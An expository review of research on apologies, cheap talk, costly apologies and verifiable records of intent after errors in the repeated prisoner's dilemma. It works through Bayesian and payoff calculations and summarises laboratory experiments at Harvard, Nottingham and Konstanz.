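# Apology, explanation and communication after errors in repeated cooperation

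## What an error does to a repeated relationship, and what a message can add

When people, firms or computer programs deal with each other repeatedly, much of their cooperation rests on reciprocity, meaning that each side helps because the other has helped before and will probably help again. Errors disrupt this cooperation. When a delivery arrives late, a colleague falls ill or a program executes the wrong order, the partner sees only the bad outcome and may mistake it for betrayal and retaliate. Economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether an apology, a statement of intent, an explanation, a payment or a proof can stop the resulting quarrel. All of these face the same difficulty, which is that a partner who did mean harm can also apologize.

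### The game

Most of this research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose cooperating takes 2 points from a player and gives the partner 4, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, while defecting changes neither score. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector gains 4. Whatever the partner does, a player is 2 points better off defecting, so a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a single round.

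Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability 7/8, called the continuation probability. Their relationship then lasts 8 rounds on average, and after any given round they can expect 7 more. A player who takes 2 extra points today may lose 2 points in each of those later rounds.

With an error rate of 1/8, an average of one intended action in eight turns into its opposite. Even if both players always mean to cooperate, 71% of their relationships will contain at least one accidental defection. Players see their partner's action but not the intention behind it, so an accidental defection looks exactly like an intended one. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports laboratory experiments at Harvard that used these numbers. *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, by Arechar,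 Dreber and colleagues (2016), later added messages to the game.

### One accident, many retaliations

Two players, Ann and Ben, both use tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Both cooperate until round 3, when Ann means to cooperate but defects by mistake.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
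| 3 | defects by accident | cooperates | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 4 | −2 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | −2 | 4 |

Ben copies Ann's defection in round 4. Ann cooperates in that round, because she is still copying his earlier cooperation, and then copies his defection in round 5. They go on taking turns. Each now averages 1 point a round instead of 2, though neither ever wanted to defect except in reply. Han, Pereira and colleagues point out in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* that tit-for-tat cannot correct an error. Only a second accident ends the alternation, and it may well make things worse. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating, but if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect from then on and earn nothing.

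Players cannot tell accidental defections from intended ones, so a player who overlooks accidents must also overlook intended defections. Arechar and colleagues conclude that any strategy that rewards cooperation has to punish some accidents, or it gives nobody an incentive to cooperate. People who cannot talk find a middle ground between punishing and overlooking defections. In the treatments where cooperation could pay, Fudenberg and colleagues found that players still cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection (leniency), and some went back to cooperating after they had punished (forgiveness). This patience rescues relationships, but it also lets an exploiter defect for a round or two without being punished.

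### Accident or intention?

Ben's problem after round 3 is one of inference, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Suppose that in the population Ben plays in, people mean 80 moves out of 100 as cooperation. One in eight of those, 10 moves, comes out as a defection by accident. People mean the other 20 moves as defections, and 17.5 of them come out that way. Ben will therefore see 27.5 defections per 100 moves, of which 10 are accidents:

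P(accident | defection) = (0.8 × 1/8) / (0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 7/8) = 0.10 / 0.275 ≈ 0.36

So even among people who nearly always mean well, a defection is more likely deliberate than not.

Now suppose players can send messages. Every player who defected by accident says "I meant to cooperate", and so do 40% of those who defected on purpose, roughly the share of liars that Arechar and colleagues found with these payoffs. Ben hears the message after 10 accidental defections and 7 intended ones (40% of 17.5), so the probability of an accident, given the message, is 10/17, or 0.59. If all the intended defectors say it too, he hears it after all 27.5 defections, and the probability is 0.36, the same as without messages.

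A message multiplies the odds that a defection was accidental by the rate at which accidental defectors send it, divided by the rate at which intentional defectors do. Here the odds start at 4 to 7 and the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the message raises them to 10 to 7. Only this ratio matters, so a longer or more contrite apology helps only if people who defected on purpose are less likely to produce it. The same is true of an explanation, meaning a statement of why the bad outcome happened. For example, "The network dropped my order" is no more convincing than "sorry" if a liar can say it just as easily.

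Prior trust matters as much as the message, and a message helps most when players already had some reason to trust each other. If people intend to cooperate in only half of their moves, an observed defection has a 0.125 probability of being an accident, and the same message, with the same proportion of liars, raises this only to 0.26.

Suppose that without forgiveness both players defect for good, and that anyone who defected on purpose will do it again next round and lose Ben's cooperation after that. Forgiving an accident is worth 2 points a round to Ben for 7 expected rounds, or 14 points. Forgiving an exploiter loses him 2 points if there is a next round, or 1.75 on average. Ben gains on average by forgiving whenever the probability of an accident exceeds 1.75/15.75, or 0.11. He should forgive at 0.59, and even at 0.36, the probability before Ann said anything. *Do Sincere Apologies Need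 to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) makes the same point in general terms: an apology that takes little sacrifice is enough when the receiver has much to gain from the relationship and little to lose from another exploitation.

But Ann can do this calculation too. If Ben forgives as a rule, she can defect on purpose, get 4 points instead of the 2 she would get by cooperating, and then go back to cooperating. Others can do the same, and then the 80% used in the calculation will no longer hold. A partner who wants to forgive accidents without inviting deliberate defections needs a sign that people who defect on purpose find hard or unprofitable to give.

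### Why believe it?

"I meant to cooperate" is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk can still be informative, depending on the speaker's interests. In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and only the applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still report, in effect, which broad range the truth lies in, though the message has to be vaguer the further apart their interests are.

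Ann is in the same position as the Sally who wants the better job regardless. She wants Ben to think her defection was an accident whether or not it was, so her message is not what Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling. A promise about the next round, such as "I will cooperate from now on", is slightly better. It can be self-committing, meaning that if Ben believes it and acts on it, Ann has an incentive to keep her word. She has no such incentive in a single round, because she does better by defecting whatever Ben believes. The promise is self-committing in a repeated game if future rounds matter enough, but an exploiter would also want Ben to believe it, in order to gain from defecting once. Farrell and Rabin find the same weakness when one firm proposes to a rival that both cut output. They suspect that such talk often works anyway, and they cite experiments on collusion in support.

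That leaves three ways for a message after a defection to be believed. The first is that the sender has no reason to lie, or dislikes lying. Some people do tell the truth against their own interest. Arechar and colleagues note that adding messages does not change the pure-strategy equilibria (the stable patterns of play in which nobody randomises). But if players rarely lie and expect others rarely to lie, messages in effect reveal intentions, and cooperation can survive where it otherwise would not. The relationship itself can also give the sender a reason to be honest. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a model of female monkeys that grunt to signal peaceful intent. Each listener believes the signal until it has once proved false, so a single deception forfeits all later peaceful contact. Honesty is therefore in the sender's interest even though she gives up nothing by grunting.

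Ben is worse off than the monkeys because one false "I meant to cooperate" never comes to light, though a series of them does. The first excuse is therefore the hardest for him to judge. A player who always means to cooperate will defect twice in a row with probability 1/64, and one who always means to defect will do so with probability 49/64, so two "accidents" in a row shift the odds against the speaker by a factor of 49. Au and Nau, in *Accident or Intention*, built a program that uses no messages and looks for errors in the pattern of a partner's moves. The simulated reciprocator in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* also updates its beliefs about a partner's type, and it often identifies selfish partners after a few interactions.

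A message can also earn belief if lying would hurt the sender more than it helps. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists several reasons lying might hurt the sender: penalties after a random audit, the effort of falsifying accounts, and the aversion to lying already mentioned. In the model, a single parameter sets how much lying hurts the sender. At zero, the model reduces to cheap talk, and as the parameter grows without limit, the sender comes close to telling the truth. In between, senders exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear. An apology can involve a simpler burden, one that is the same for the apologiser whether or not the words are true. This can still work, for reasons the next part explains.

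The remaining way is verifiable evidence, a record that the partner can check and a liar cannot easily produce, such as a log showing that Ann entered "cooperate" and the system executed "defect". In the Bayes calculation, the rate at which intended defectors send the message falls to zero, and the probability of an accident rises to 1. When everyone with good news can prove it, listeners take silence for bad news, a result in economics that Kartik calls unraveling. If every accidental defector could show a log, Ben would be right to treat a missing log as an admission. If only half of them could, the probability that a defection without a log was an accident would drop from 0.36 to 0.22, so players with logs would benefit partly at the expense of honest players without them.

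### How much an apology must cost

Suppose Ann can attach a payment to her apology, and Ben forgives her fully if she pays but defects for good if she does not. How much his forgiveness is worth to Ann depends on how she plans to act once he has forgiven her.

If Ben's partner is an exploiter, forgiveness lets her defect again in the next round while Ben cooperates. She would earn 4 points, but the next round happens only with probability 7/8, so forgiveness is worth 3.5 points to her. If she is a cooperator who slipped, forgiveness lets her earn 2 points a round for an expected 7 more rounds, so it is worth 14 points. Giving up between 3.5 and 14 points to be forgiven is therefore worthwhile for a cooperator but not for an exploiter. An apology that requires such a sacrifice is a separating signal, so Ben can infer from it which type of partner he has.

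Ohtsubo and Watanabe derived a condition of this kind for apologies. Write b<sub>e</sub> for the gain from one exploitation, b<sub>c</sub> for the gain from one round of mutual cooperation, w for the continuation probability and a for the cost of the apology. Their condition is

b<sub>e</sub> < a < b<sub>c</sub> × w/(1 − w)

With the payoffs used here, it gives a range from 4 to 14. The lower end is 4 rather than 3.5 because the calculation does not multiply the exploiter's gain by the chance of another round. Once that is corrected, the range depends on the length of the relationship as follows.

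| Continuation probability | Expected further rounds | Forgiveness is worth, to an exploiter | Forgiveness is worth, to a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 7/8 | 7 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 19/20 | 19 | 3.8 | 38 |

A longer future greatly raises what a cooperator can gain but hardly changes what an exploiter can. At a continuation probability of 1/2, the range of workable apology prices closes, and no price can sustain cooperation. Below that same probability, in the game without errors, the threat of ending cooperation no longer deters anyone from defecting.

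A costly apology can deter an exploiter from repeatedly offending and apologising, because the exploiter bears the cost each time. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) illustrates this with two people who steal a baker's cupcakes. One plans a long and friendly relationship with the baker, and a single costly apology secures all of it. The other will steal again tomorrow and then have to apologise again. In the numbers above, each apology gets the exploiter one more chance worth 3.5, so an apology that costs more than 3.5 is never worthwhile for the exploiter.

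Strictly, the payment reveals only Ann's plan for the future, not what happened in round 3. A player who defected on purpose, thought better of it and now wants to cooperate would also pay up to 14. Ohtsubo and Watanabe allow for this by letting the hidden fact be either that the act was an accident or that the offender sincerely repents, since both go with future cooperation. Knowing Ann's plan may be enough for Ben. The ambiguity doesn't make planned defection worthwhile, because defecting on purpose and then making up brings only 2 extra points, less than any price in the range. Someone who has to establish what actually happened, in order to assign blame or repair a fault, will learn little from a payment and should ask for evidence.

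This argument also holds no matter who receives the money. The money spent on a costly apology may benefit no one, as when the offender gives up a day's wages to apologise in person, or it may go to the victim as compensation. Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether an apology impresses people when the money is simply wasted. Participants were told that a partner, who was in fact fictitious, had given them only 200 of 1,000 yen and had then apologised, either for free or by paying a fee that the participants did not receive. They judged the apology with the fee more sincere, and after receiving it they tended not to send a complaint when they had the chance.

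The range from 3.5 to 14 rests on some generous simplifications, the first being that no more errors occur. If errors continue at a rate of 1/8, two players who mean to cooperate earn 1.75 points a round, against 0.25 if both mean to defect, and each has to pay for her own error in one round out of eight. The most a cooperator would pay per error then falls from 14 points to 5.6 if the payment is wasted, but only to 10.5 if it goes to the partner, since each player then receives payments as often as she makes them. The exploiter's limit falls much less, from 3.5 to about 3. The workable range is therefore about 3 to 5.6 for wasted payments and about 3 to 10.5 for compensation.

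The calculation also assumes that payment guarantees forgiveness and that an exploiter who does not pay is certain to be punished. Ann's payment is worth only the difference it makes to Ben's behaviour, and both ends of the range shrink in proportion to that difference. If Ben would have forgiven her 70% of the time anyway, which is about how often players in the study by Fudenberg and colleagues let a first defection pass, the payment raises her chance of forgiveness by only 30 percentage points. The range then runs from about 1 to about 4, so a cooperator who has to pay 5 for an apology does better to say nothing and hope to be forgiven.

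## Intentions shown and intentions claimed: two experiments on a noisy dilemma

After her accident in round 3, Ann has two cheaper options than paying for forgiveness. She can claim that she meant to cooperate, or she can show Ben a record of that intention. Two laboratory experiments by overlapping teams tested these options in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same error rate (1/8) and continuation probability (7/8) as before. In one, the computer showed players what their partners had meant to do, while in the other, players could only tell each other what they had meant.

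### When players can see intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, compared three versions of the game with 338 participants at Harvard. One version had no errors, and the other two had errors at the same rate. In the version with hidden intentions, each player saw only the partner's actual move. In the version with shown intentions, each player also saw, after every round, which move the partner had chosen. The options were labelled A and B to avoid hinting at cooperation or betrayal, and players earned a dollar for every 30 points on top of a $10 fee.

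Cooperating always cost 2 points. In some sessions it gave the partner 3 points, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, and in others it gave 8, a ratio of 4. The table shows how often players chose to cooperate.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Rounds | Intentions hidden | Intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | All | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 1.5 | First | 54% | 75% | 73% |
| 4 | All | 59% | 75% | 78% |
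| 4 | First | 76% | 86% | 83% |

Showing intentions raised cooperation over all rounds at both ratios, to about the level of the games without errors (the gap between 60% and 49% could be due to chance). At a ratio of 4, the first-round difference between hidden and shown intentions could also be due to chance, so most of the gain there came from keeping cooperation going once it had started.

These rates come from the last four games of each session, because players changed their behaviour with experience. First-round cooperation rose from game to game when players could see intentions, and stayed flat when they could not. Players who cannot tell accidents from betrayals also find it hard to learn how cooperative other people are.

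### Why accidents need no punishment

Both players lose points when one punishes the other, so punishment is useful only for deterring deliberate defection. If Ben can see what Ann chose, punishing her for an accident deters nothing, since she could not have chosen to avoid it. In the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, players therefore respond only to intentions, not to outcomes. They could reach the same equilibrium in a game without errors that had the same average payoffs.

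The strategy Grim, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects for good, shows how much this matters. At a ratio of 1.5, allowing for errors, players earn an average of 0.875 points a round if both mean to cooperate and 0.125 if both mean to defect. With shown intentions, Grim can ignore accidents, so two players who use it cooperate for all 8 expected rounds and earn 7 points each. A player who defects on purpose in the first round earns less than half as much, with 2.375 points in that round and 0.125 in each of the 7 expected rounds after it, or 3.25 in total.

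When intentions are hidden, Grim has to respond to every defection. Even if both players intend to cooperate, a round passes without an accident only 49 times in 64, so cooperation soon collapses and each player can expect 3.27 points. Defecting on purpose at the start brings an expected 3.47. Ann has so little future cooperation to lose that Grim's threat no longer deters her.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Hidden: cooperate | Hidden: defect first | Shown: cooperate | Shown: defect first |
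|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.27 | 3.47 | 7.00 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 6.54 | 5.43 | 14.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 19.63 | 13.30 | 42.00 | 12.00 |

The table gives expected points over a whole game against a partner who plays Grim. More patient strategies waste less cooperation than Grim, but patience does not help at a ratio of 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues, whose earlier sessions supplied the hidden-intention games, state that constant defection is the only equilibrium at that ratio when intentions are hidden. Showing intentions therefore makes cooperation stable at 1.5, which fits the larger effect there (28 percentage points, compared with 16 at a ratio of 4).

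A stable pattern of cooperation may still be too risky to try, but at a ratio of 1.5, Ann does not need to be especially optimistic about other people to cooperate. Suppose half of her possible partners play an intention-based Grim and the other half always defect. Rand and colleagues calculate that she would average 26/64 of a point per round by playing intention-based Grim herself and 17/64 by always defecting.

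Most players responded to intentions. When the partner's choice and actual move differed, a player's next choice matched the partner's choice 82% of the time. Rand and colleagues also estimated which mixture of 17 strategies best explained players' choices, allowing for occasional slips in following them. Strategies that ignored outcomes made up 77% of the mixture at a ratio of 1.5 and 69% at a ratio of 4.

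Players also used simpler strategies when they could see intentions. Among the cooperative strategies, 74% at a ratio of 1.5 and 81% at a ratio of 4 depended on nothing earlier than the previous round, compared with 43% at both ratios when intentions were hidden. People in noisy games seem to use much of their long memory to work out what their partners meant. Players who could see intentions were still fairly lenient. At a ratio of 4, they let a partner's first deliberate defection pass 55% of the time, not far below the 66% for a first defection of unknown cause.

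### Players who punished accidents anyway

At a ratio of 1.5, about 15% of players followed a strategy that punished accidents even though the screen identified them. They cooperated until their partner had two bad rounds in a row, then defected for two rounds. A round counted as bad if the partner either meant to defect or did so by mistake. The regression estimates imply that players at this ratio as a whole cooperated about 92% of the time after a partner had meant to cooperate and done so, and about 78% of the time after a partner had meant to cooperate but defected by mistake.

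Rand and colleagues offer two explanations but could not distinguish between them. Some people may dislike earning less than their partner and retaliate to close the gap, which sacrifices less when cooperation is worth little. Or Ben may accept from the record that Ann's defection in round 3 was an accident, but worry that she expects him to misread it and will defect in round 4 to protect herself.

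Strategies that took account of both intentions and outcomes became more common with experience, rising from 9% in the first four games to 19% in the last four at a ratio of 1.5, and from 4% to 19% at a ratio of 4. Players had little financial reason to drop them. Given how everyone else played, the punitive strategy earned an expected 5.2 points a game against 5.5 for the best strategies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Players at a ratio of 4 also used outcomes differently, and more leniently. About 19% of them excused a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident.

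The way the experimenters described the errors may have helped players excuse them. In an earlier experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, chance affected the payoffs instead of changing people's moves, and players learned to cooperate more slowly. Rand and colleagues therefore asked 96 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how intentional a bad outcome was after someone chose the cooperative option. The average was 2.27 when the instructions described an error that reversed the choice, and 3.33 when they described the same odds as a lottery attached to the option. Outside the laboratory, many accidents resemble the lottery because the person who caused the harm knew there was some risk of it. A record of good intentions may excuse such a person less than it excuses a player whose move a computer reversed.

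### When players can only claim

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), the published version of their 2016 paper, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues let players state their intentions but gave partners no way to check them. The 312 participants played at the University of Nottingham, at benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 2. In half of the sessions, players could not communicate. In the others, each player chose a move and a message, "I chose A" or "I chose B", at the same time. Errors could reverse the move but never the message, and the partner saw the message together with the move actually carried out.

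Players therefore chose their message before they knew whether an accident would happen. A cooperator routinely sent "I chose A", which served as an excuse only when the computer reversed the move. A deliberate defector who wanted the same excuse had to lie in advance. Players could not stay silent, express regret or go into detail, so the experiment tests only a claim about intention, not the other parts of an apology. Arechar and colleagues expected this to understate the effects of communication, because free-form messages often have larger effects in other settings.

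| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Rounds | No messages | Messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | 47% | 60% | 0.044 |
| 2 | All | 33% | 44% | 0.012 |
| 1.5 | First | 39% | 28% | 0.063 |
| 1.5 | All | 25% | 21% | 0.313 |

The percentages again show how often players chose to cooperate, this time over all games, since behaviour hardly changed with experience. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if messages had no effect. Messages increased cooperation at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.5, where they may have made players slightly less willing to cooperate in the first round. Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages made players more suspicious of each other, but the first-round drop is only marginally significant and the overall drop could easily be chance.

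### How many of the excuses were true

Messages matched intentions in 78% of moves at a ratio of 2 and in 68% at a ratio of 1.5. Almost all the lies came from players who chose to defect and claimed to have cooperated. Messages matched intentions more often at a ratio of 2, where cooperation was worth more, because there were more cooperators, and they had no reason to lie. Defectors were about equally honest at both ratios, admitting their intention 61% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 60% at 1.5.

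In each treatment, at least 92% of players lied at some point, though most lied in no more than 30% of their moves. They were least honest about their first deliberate defection in a game, when honesty mattered most. The chance of admitting it was only 45% at a ratio of 2 and 49% at 1.5. Admissions became more common later in a game, especially after the partner had openly defected too. By then there was little trust left to exploit, and a player who was retaliating may have wanted the partner to know it.

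When a defection came with the message "I chose to cooperate", the claim was true in 24% of cases at a ratio of 2 and in only 8% at a ratio of 1.5. Defectors lied at almost the same rate in both treatments, so the gap reflects how often players intended to cooperate. At a ratio of 2, players intended to cooperate in 44 moves out of 100. The computer turned about 5.5 of those into defections and left 49 of the 56 intended defections unchanged. About 10% of all defections were therefore accidents, compared with about 4% at a ratio of 1.5. The claim roughly doubled these low probabilities.

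These probabilities can explain why talk helped at one ratio and not at the other. By the earlier calculation, at a ratio of 2 Ben gains by forgiving if the probability of an accident is above 0.11. At a ratio of 1.5, a restored partnership is worth 7 points to him instead of 14, but he still loses 1.75 by forgiving an exploiter, so the threshold rises to 1.75/8.75, or 0.20. At a ratio of 2, the claim raises the probability that an average defection was an accident from just below the threshold to well above it. At 1.5, the excuse is true 8% of the time, which is far below the threshold.

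The averages are only a rough guide to what a player should have done in a particular round, because they include many defections from late in a game, after cooperation had broken down. A first defection after several cooperative rounds is much more likely to be an accident. Players' behaviour still followed the same pattern. When a partner defected but claimed good intentions, players cooperated 33% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 14% at a ratio of 1.5.

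### The second excuse

A claim was much more effective when the partner had a good record. The next table shows how often players cooperated after a defection, depending on what had happened the round before.

| What the partner did | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and claimed an accident | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
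| Defected and claimed an accident twice in a row | 16% | 7% |

After a cooperative round, a partner who claimed an accident received forgiveness 23 percentage points more often than one who admitted the defection at a ratio of 2, and 17 points more often at 1.5. So players did pay attention to the words. But a second claim in a row left the partner worse off than a single honest admission. The most common strategy in the estimates for a ratio of 2, at 30%, had just this form: it punished an admitted defection at once but waited for two claimed accidents in succession before punishing. (With messages, even the best-fitting mixture of strategies failed to predict more than a quarter of choices, so such shares are approximate.)

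The loss of patience makes sense because two accidents in a row are rare, but it hurts unlucky cooperators. In a game of eight rounds, a player who always means to cooperate has about a 10% chance of two consecutive accidents, and most partners will then respond as if the second excuse were a lie. Only a record could have shown them that the player meant to cooperate.

### Why talk matters although it adds no equilibrium

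In theory, the messages should not have changed what players could achieve. Suppose Ann and Ben are in an equilibrium in which neither of them randomises. Ben already knows what Ann will choose and say in every situation, so her message tells him nothing new. If the experimenters removed the messages, both players could still follow their plans and would have fewer ways to depart from them, so they would still be in equilibrium in the game without talk. Messages therefore add no pure-strategy equilibrium and do not stabilise cooperation that was unstable without them.

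Ben may then have to punish Ann even for a defection he knows was accidental, because otherwise she could use the same excuse for deliberate ones.

The argument fails if players randomise privately. Ben then doesn't know in advance what Ann has chosen, so her report can carry information. Kandori (1999), in *Check Your Partners' Behavior by Randomization*, proves that when everyone sees the same imperfect signals, communication combined with private randomisation can make partnerships efficient where this would otherwise be impossible. Arechar and colleagues note that nobody had worked out what such strategies could achieve in their game. The argument also depends on both players seeing the same moves, and communication is known to help more when each side sees something different.

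People in an experiment do not start out in equilibrium, however, and have to guess what their partners will do. At a ratio of 2, cooperation can be stable but is risky to try. If everyone else either plays Grim or always defects, Grim is the better choice only if more than about 57% of the others play it too. The share of players who opened with cooperation was 47% without messages and 60% with them. Few of them played anything as unforgiving as Grim, so the comparison with 57% is loose, but it shows how a modest rise in trust can make cooperation worthwhile. Arechar and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation, that mostly honest messages made cooperation more rewarding and more players were then willing to take the risk. At a ratio of 1.5, there was no simple cooperative equilibrium to reach.

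The messages carried information only because many people did not lie when lying would have earned them more. At a ratio of 1.5, players who always defected and always claimed otherwise earned 0.39 points a round, more than players using any other strategy. Players who always defected and said so earned 0.26, yet there were twice as many of them (41% against 20%). At a ratio of 2, the liars earned 0.99 points and the open defectors 0.80, but the open defectors again outnumbered the liars, by 22% to 6%. Either these people disliked lying or they had not discovered that it earned more.

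At a ratio of 2, cooperators averaged 0.91 points a round despite the liars, against 0.84 for players who always defected, whether or not they lied about it. Without messages, cooperators and defectors had earned practically the same. But the constant liars did about as well as the cooperators, so the payoffs alone would not have kept the messages honest. If players had copied whichever form of defection earned more, all the defectors would have ended up claiming accidents, and Ben could have learned nothing from a claim.

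### What proof adds to a claim

The two experiments share only one payoff ratio, 1.5. There the contrast is large.

| At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5 | Intentions claimed | Intentions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cooperation, all rounds | −4 points (25% to 21%) | +28 points (32% to 60%) |
| Change in cooperation, first round | −11 points (39% to 28%) | +21 points (54% to 75%) |
| Next move matched the partner's claimed or shown intention when the outcome differed | 29% | 84% |
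| Cooperation after a claimed or proven accident | 14% | about 78% |

The last row comes closest to measuring what proof does for someone in Ann's position. Even when the partner had cooperated the round before, a claimed accident was met with cooperation only 31% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of proof, because partners who really meant to cooperate were more likely to be in relationships that were already going well. But proof works partly by letting Ben tell these partners from liars who make the same claim.

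Differences between the participants could explain some of the contrast. Harvard students were already more cooperative than Nottingham students. At a ratio of 2 with no information about intentions, Fudenberg and colleagues found cooperation in 49% of all rounds and 75% of first rounds, against 33% and 47% in Nottingham. Arechar and colleagues suspect that this gap came from either the participants or the lengths of the games, which varied more in Nottingham. The Harvard figures were probably not a fluke, because another team later replicated the experiment with Caltech students. At a ratio of 1.5, though, the two groups differed by only 7 percentage points when they had neither claims nor proof, and by 39 points when one had claims and the other had proof. Differences between the participants could explain that increase only if they mattered much more once the groups had claims or proof.

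The Harvard comparison also has weaknesses. The sessions with shown intentions took place years after those with hidden intentions, so players were not randomly assigned to a version. The sessions with shown intentions were also small, with 44 players at a ratio of 1.5 and 40 at a ratio of 4. The Harvard rates describe experienced players in their last four games, while the Nottingham rates cover all games. This difference probably matters little, because Arechar and colleagues found similar results in the last four games alone.

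At other ratios, we can only guess how much more proof helps than a claim, because these experiments did not test claims at a ratio of 4 or proof at a ratio of 2. If proof at a ratio of 2 would have added between 16 and 28 percentage points, as it did at the ratios on either side, then the 11 points that claims added would be roughly 40% to 70% of its effect. Arechar and colleagues likewise conclude that cheap talk provides some, but not all, of the benefit of visible intentions. Proof seems to matter most when cooperation is only modestly profitable, because a claim is then less likely to be true and acting on it is less worth the risk.

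Besides excusing accidents, the display at Harvard also exposed deliberate defections. It showed every choice in every round, whether or not the player wanted the partner to see it, so a player who chose to defect could not pass the defection off as an error or take credit for cooperating by mistake. Some of the extra cooperation may have come from players who would have defected if they could have hidden it. An agent that decides which records to disclose would give its partner less protection. To separate this deterrent effect from the effect of excusing accidents, an experiment would have to let players prove their accidents but keep their other intentions private.

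## Free conversation when each side sees something different

So far, Ann has always known when one of her moves went wrong. Outside the laboratory, people often learn that they have caused harm only when someone complains. If a parcel breaks in transit, the supplier knows only that it was in good order when it was shipped, and the customer knows only that it arrived broken. Under such private monitoring, each side has its own imperfect signal of what the other did and does not know what the other saw. If Ann doesn't know that Ben saw a defection, she cannot apologise for it or explain it, and when he retaliates, she will think he started the quarrel.

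In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested whether free conversation helps. Their 458 participants at the University of Konstanz each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each move had a 10% chance of appearing to the partner as the opposite move. The table gives the expected points per round (Ann's first), with 50 points worth one euro.

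| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 27, 27 | 3, 35 |
| Ann defects | 35, 3 | 19, 19 |

The experiment had three versions, which differed in what players could see. Under perfect monitoring, they saw both what their partner had chosen and what had arrived, much like the Harvard players who could see intentions. Under public monitoring, they saw how both moves had arrived but not what their partner had chosen, so Ann knew when her own move had reached Ben as a defection. Under private monitoring, Ann saw only her own choice and the move that reached her from Ben.

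In each version, some pairs could not communicate, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. Unlike the Nottingham players, those who could chat could write whatever they liked.

### When one early talk is enough

In the 2018 working paper, Dvorak and Fehrler estimated how often players cooperated in the first round of their last three games:

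| Monitoring | No chat | One early chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 38% | 98% | 100% |
| Public | 28% | 92% | 97% |
| Private | 43% | 96% | 98% |

A single chat got almost everyone to start by cooperating. Without it, cooperation was low in all three versions, and players who could see intentions cooperated no more than the others. Cooperation was riskier at Konstanz than at Harvard, which may explain the apparent conflict with the Harvard results. If everyone else either plays Grim or always defects, a player who can see intentions should cooperate only if at least 40% of the others play Grim. In the Harvard game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, the threshold is 29%.

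The versions differed more in what happened after the first round. The next table covers all seven games and gives changes in percentage points.

| Monitoring | Rise in cooperation from one early chat | Fall over 11 rounds, one early chat | Fall over 11 rounds, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 53 | 10 | 0 |
| Public | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Private | 44 | 35 | under 1 |

The content of the early chats helps explain this. Almost every pair discussed a proposal that both cooperate, but very few discussed what to do if one of them seemed to defect. Under perfect monitoring, this agreement is enough, because Ben can check after each round whether Ann has kept it, and an accident does not count as breaking it. Under public or private monitoring, at least one move arrives as a defection in 19% of rounds even if both players keep the agreement, and this will happen at least once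 in 54% of relationships. Ben then has to decide alone whether the agreement still holds, unless he can talk to Ann again.

The evidence that repeated talk matters more under imperfect monitoring is good but not overwhelming. Chatting before every round raised average cooperation in all three versions, by 17 percentage points under public monitoring. That gain was significantly larger than the gain under perfect monitoring only in the last of the seven games. Over all games, cooperation clearly fell more slowly under public and private monitoring when players could keep talking. The evidence for this was weaker in the last three games alone (p = 0.18 under public monitoring and 0.08 under private).

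Repeated talk also changed how players responded to an apparent defection. The estimates below are again for the last three games and show the chance that a player cooperated next.

| What the player had just done and seen | Monitoring | No chat | One early chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, saw a defection | Public | 43% | 68% | 79% |
| Cooperated, saw a defection | Private | 43% | 59% | 73% |
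| Defected, saw a defection | Public | 8% | 14% | 34% |
| Defected, saw a defection | Private | 4% | 7% | 37% |

The first two rows show leniency, which rose with an early chat and further when players could talk before every round. The last two rows show how often players tried to cooperate again after a round in which they had defected and seen a defection. They rarely did so unless they could talk at that point, so an agreement made at the start does little to end a conflict, though it prevents some.

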